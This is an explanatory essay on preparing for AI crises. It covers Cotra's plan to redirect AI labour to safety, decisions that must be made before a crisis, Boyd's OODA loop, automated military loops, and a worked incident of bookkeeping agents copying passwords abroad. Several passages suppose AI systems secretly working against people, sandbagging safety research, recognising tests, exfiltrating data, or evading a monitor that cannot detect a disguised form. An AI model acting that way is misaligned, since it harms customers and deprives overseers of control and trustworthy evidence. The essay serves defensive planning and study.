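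Two announcements in September 2026 would add to this capacity. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Later that month, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the two sides' next exchange was due by November. Evaluators inside a company could help outsiders learn of incidents sooner. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned after 84 days. But the evaluators would add knowledge without much ability to act if they could neither tell outsiders what they had seen nor ask for a test to stop. The channel depends on each side having a knowledgeable official who can respond at any hour.

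### Turning AI labour to safety

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a different use of capacity in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025. She expects AI systems to eventually do most of the work of improving AI. By default, she thinks, it might take only about 12 months from that point to reach systems that nobody can control. During those months, she wants companies and funders to move a large share of their AI labour from building better AI to making it safe, patching software flaws, defending against disease and helping people negotiate. She says the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain some version of this.

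The plan works only if the period lasts at least six months or so and people notice that it has begun. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The plan could also fail if AI systems became excellent at improving AI but remained poor at everything else. If they were secretly working against people, they would have a reason to do safety research badly, so somebody would have to check their work, which would slow it down.

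Cotra thinks the most likely cause of failure is that companies won't go through with moving their AI labour to safety work. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, notes that none has said what fraction it would move. Cotra imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers that assigns 100 of them, or 0.1 per cent, to safety. She would like companies to report the share and raise it step by step as their systems improve, so that no manager has to order a huge change in a week. She says a law requiring half of all computing power to go to safety would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to know enough to judge which projects count.

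The date of a company's switch may matter less than one would expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that if present trends continue until AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort will then grow at least 25-fold a year. If growth held steady at that rate for 12 months, about 5 per cent of the year's AI labour would fall in the first three months and about 58 per cent in the last three. A company that started three months late would therefore lose far less labour than one that lost control three months earlier than it expected. So lengthening the period helps more than starting promptly, and Cotra would prefer the world to take ten or twenty years over the change. But the calculation counts only labour. Some safety experiments have to be run one after another, and adding researchers cannot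 make up for three months lost on those.

Some things have to be ready before crunch time. Cotra's examples are protective equipment and vaccines, which need to be stockpiled because factories can't speed up as quickly as software. A foundation could also buy computer chips, rent them out in ordinary years and take them back when it needs them. Or it could hold shares in chip makers, so that its investments gain value when the price of computing rises. The foundation would still need an AI company's permission to run the best models on its own chips, and a company far ahead of its competitors might refuse.

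The foundation would also have to be able to decide. At Open Philanthropy, a grant usually started with a fairly junior employee and then went through two or more layers of approval. Cotra doubts that anyone would commit a billion dollars that way. Wiblin imagined himself in charge and thought he would dither, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

### What cannot wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to make more decisions in advance. The paper asks readers to imagine the technology of the past century arriving in ten years. At that pace the Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part, wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. People and governments would not think ten times faster to match,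 so they would lose the chance to learn by slow trial and error.

A serious objection to relying on adaptation is that people can adapt only after surviving the first mistake. If someone uses AI to take permanent control of a government, or releases an engineered virus, people can learn from the event but can't undo it. The capacity to respond still helps limit the damage, but preventing the event depends on decisions made before it.

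Waiting can also destroy an option, although officials who wait normally learn more and decide better. The Forethought paper describes an agreement that governments can make only while they don't know who will win the race to advanced AI. Today the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of its benefits to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, so both could gain by promising to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign, so officials who wait for better information will miss the chance.

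Acting early also has a drawback. *Slowing AI*, a short post on when to slow development, points out that a leading company can use its lead to pause now or to pause later, but not both. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has nevertheless written a detailed proposal for slowing down, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, he wants to replace the race between developers with roughly a decade of slower and more open development. Better-informed governments could carry out such a plan more easily, but they would still have to agree on it, and several governments can't reach agreement in the week when the plan becomes necessary.

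Capacity can also go unused because nobody knows when to use it, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the July break-in. The Forethought paper warns that if AI advances in a series of modest steps, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious has begun. It suggests agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. That share would be hard to measure. If AI wrote nine-tenths of a company's code while people chose every project, one official might put the share at 90 per cent and another at 20.

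Winter and Bullock agree with the Forethought paper on building the capacity to respond, and differ from it mostly over agreements that have to be made in advance. The Forethought paper also recommends training civil servants to use AI, paying government experts more and building AI tools for forecasting, because these would help with dangers that nobody has foreseen. Winter and Bullock would write some triggers into law.

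### Whom Boyd's method could confuse

Boyd's method works against an enemy but not against a natural disaster such as a flood. An AI crisis could have four quite different causes, and the method suits only some of them.

| Cause | Could responders confuse it? | Would that help? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival government | Yes | Often not, since a confused rival may attack |
| A person misusing AI | Yes | Usually |
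| An AI system acting on its own | Perhaps | Perhaps, for a while |
| An accident | No | No, and it would confuse other responders |

A criminal using a stolen model is the closest to the kind of opponent Boyd had in mind. Defenders can leave false passwords for him to find, change their systems at irregular times and make him doubt his partners.

Confusing a rival government is much more dangerous. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) cites a 2020 RAND wargame whose organisers found that widespread AI and autonomous systems could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. Decisions at machine speed added to the risk, and the machines responded less well than people to an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. Daniels also warns against assuming that an adversary makes decisions the way one's own side does. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side usually wants the other to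 understand what is happening, and the US–China incident channel exists for that purpose.

An AI system acts on a picture of its situation that comes from its training and from what it reads while working, so a planted file could mislead it. But there is little reason to think that repeated surprises would make AI agents panic or lose trust in one another, which is how Boyd expected an army to collapse. Deceiving AI systems could also undermine the tests developers use to learn how they behave. OpenAI already worries that a model may recognise a test, and a model that has learned to expect planted evidence would be harder to test.

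Responders may not know which of the four they face, as in the July break-in. Until they do, they can follow the players in RAND's exercise and choose steps that help in nearly every case, such as isolating the affected machines, saving records and replacing passwords. Warning other possible victims is harder to judge, because a public warning would also reach any thief.

### Letting AI run the fast loop

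Armed forces have begun to hand parts of the loop to machines because people are slow. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes three stages of this change. Software first combines observation and orientation into a single picture of the battlefield. It then forecasts what the enemy will do. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", software acts by itself whenever its confidence in a prediction passes a set level. Ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx already work roughly this way, because a crew has only seconds to stop a missile. People decide beforehand when the machine may act instead of deciding each time, so automating the loop makes advance planning more important.

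One reader who commented on White's article objected that a combined picture of the battlefield only improves observation. Orientation also involves noticing what is missing, imagining how an action could fail, and working out why events are happening. The same reader pointed out that a confidence score depends on data and labels that people chose months earlier. Suppose a company trains a monitor on recorded sessions of AI agents at work, and half of those sessions involved theft. In ordinary use, only one session in 100 does. When the monitor reports 95 per cent confidence of theft, that means odds of 19 to 1, which would be right if theft and innocence were equally common. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence raises the odds only to 19 to 99, so the real chance of theft is about 16 per cent.

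In *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the psychologist Brandt Smith describes another way a military staff's understanding of a situation can go wrong. When a unit's first strikes succeed, its staff ask fewer questions. The enemy then changes his habits and the strikes stop working. The analysts adjust their thresholds and collect more data, but they don't doubt the pattern they have been tracking. AI makes this worse because it keeps producing confident recommendations and leaves less time to question them. Smith's remedy is a review that begins when things are going well. Before giving a system more speed or independence, the staff write down their current explanation, at least one rival, and what would prove each wrong.

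Smith offers limited evidence, a simple simulation in which agents keep using a strategy that has stopped working. He presents it only as an illustration of the mechanism, and it doesn't show how often real units behave this way. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles Boyd's warning about refining a concept that no longer fits reality.

White's strongest warning concerns two automated systems that react to each other. On 6 May 2010, trading programs drove down American share prices, erasing roughly a trillion dollars of value within minutes. He imagines a faulty sensor setting off the same kind of spiral between two nuclear powers. But the 2010 crash also shows how automation can help. An automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. No official could have noticed the problem and ordered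 the pause in time.

Machines should therefore be quicker to stop actions than to start them. White wants restraint to be the automatic response to uncertainty. He also wants commanders to demand near-certainty from the software in an ambiguous crisis but accept less in urgent self-defence. Staff would reconstruct a random selection of the machine's plans by hand to keep their judgement in practice.

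### Eight preparations for one incident

Suppose a software company rents out AI agents that do the bookkeeping for 40 firms. At 23:00 on a Friday, a monitor reports that some of the agents are copying customers' passwords to servers in two other countries. A thief may be directing them, a faulty update may be causing it, or the agents may be pursuing a purpose of their own. The company has eight preparations to consider, and it can sort them with four questions.

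The first is how long each one takes to arrange. All eight would take days at least, so the company can't leave any of them until Friday night.

The next question is whether the staff on duty will recognise when to use a measure. If they will, the company can write down a trigger and an action. If its use depends on what has gone wrong, the company should keep it as capacity. The number of parties also matters. A manager can decide alone at midnight, but she can't negotiate with 40 firms, so whatever needs many people's consent should go into a plan.

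Reversibility determines how much evidence the staff need before acting. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, c the cost of acting on a false alarm, and h the harm from holding back when the alarm is real. Acting is worthwhile when ph is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (c + h)

If halting the agents by mistake costs $10,000 and failing to halt a real theft costs $2 million, the company should halt them whenever the chance of theft is above 0.5 per cent. Cutting all 40 customers off from the internet by mistake might cost $5 million in missed payments and lost business, and failing to do so when the danger is real might cause $8 million of harm, so the company should do it only if the chance is above 38 per cent. When the monitor reports 95 per cent, the actual chance is about 16 per cent, which is ample to justify halting the agents but too low to justify cutting off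 the customers.

| Preparation | Time to arrange | Clear moment to use it? | Can staff undo it? | Parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to halt the agents | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes, within an hour | 1 | Plan, with an automatic trigger |
| List of people to call | 3 days | Yes | They can correct a message | 45 | Plan |
| Order in which to cancel passwords | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes, after a day's disruption | 41 | Plan |
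| Agreement with server operators abroad | 6 months | Yes | Mostly | 3 | Plan |
| Records of everything the agents do | 1 month | No | Yes | 1 | Capacity |
| Forensic staff | 1 year | No | Yes | 1 | Capacity |
| Spare computing capacity | 4 months | No | Yes | 2 | Capacity |
| Power to cut customers off from the internet | 6 months | No | Only partly | 41 | Some of each |

The cut-off power can only be partly planned in advance. Customers have to accept it in their contracts, and the company has to name the two managers who can use it. But it has no automatic trigger, because using it requires much stronger evidence, which somebody has to weigh.

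The records cost little, but nobody can record on Saturday what the agents did on Friday. The company can't tell in advance whether it will need the spare computers to restore customers' files, rerun the agents' work or search the records. In the meantime it could rent them out, as Cotra suggested on 80,000 Hours, with a contract that returns them within an hour.

On the night of the incident, the software halts the agents at 23:01. The manager calls the customers and the server operators and starts cancelling passwords, beginning with those for bank accounts. By 04:00 the forensic staff have found that an update accidentally changed where the agents save their backup files, so nobody needs to cut the customers off. With plans but no forensic capacity, the company could have stopped the agents and protected the passwords, but it would not have known whether it was safe to restart. Without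 the plans, the forensic staff would have begun the night looking for telephone numbers and for someone authorized to stop the agents.

The table will go out of date. Once the forensic staff have seen this fault, they can write a check for it, and the next case may take them ten minutes instead of five hours. But a later version of the agents might send data out in a form the monitor does not detect. The automatic halt would then not trigger, and the company would depend on someone reading the records closely enough to notice something odd.
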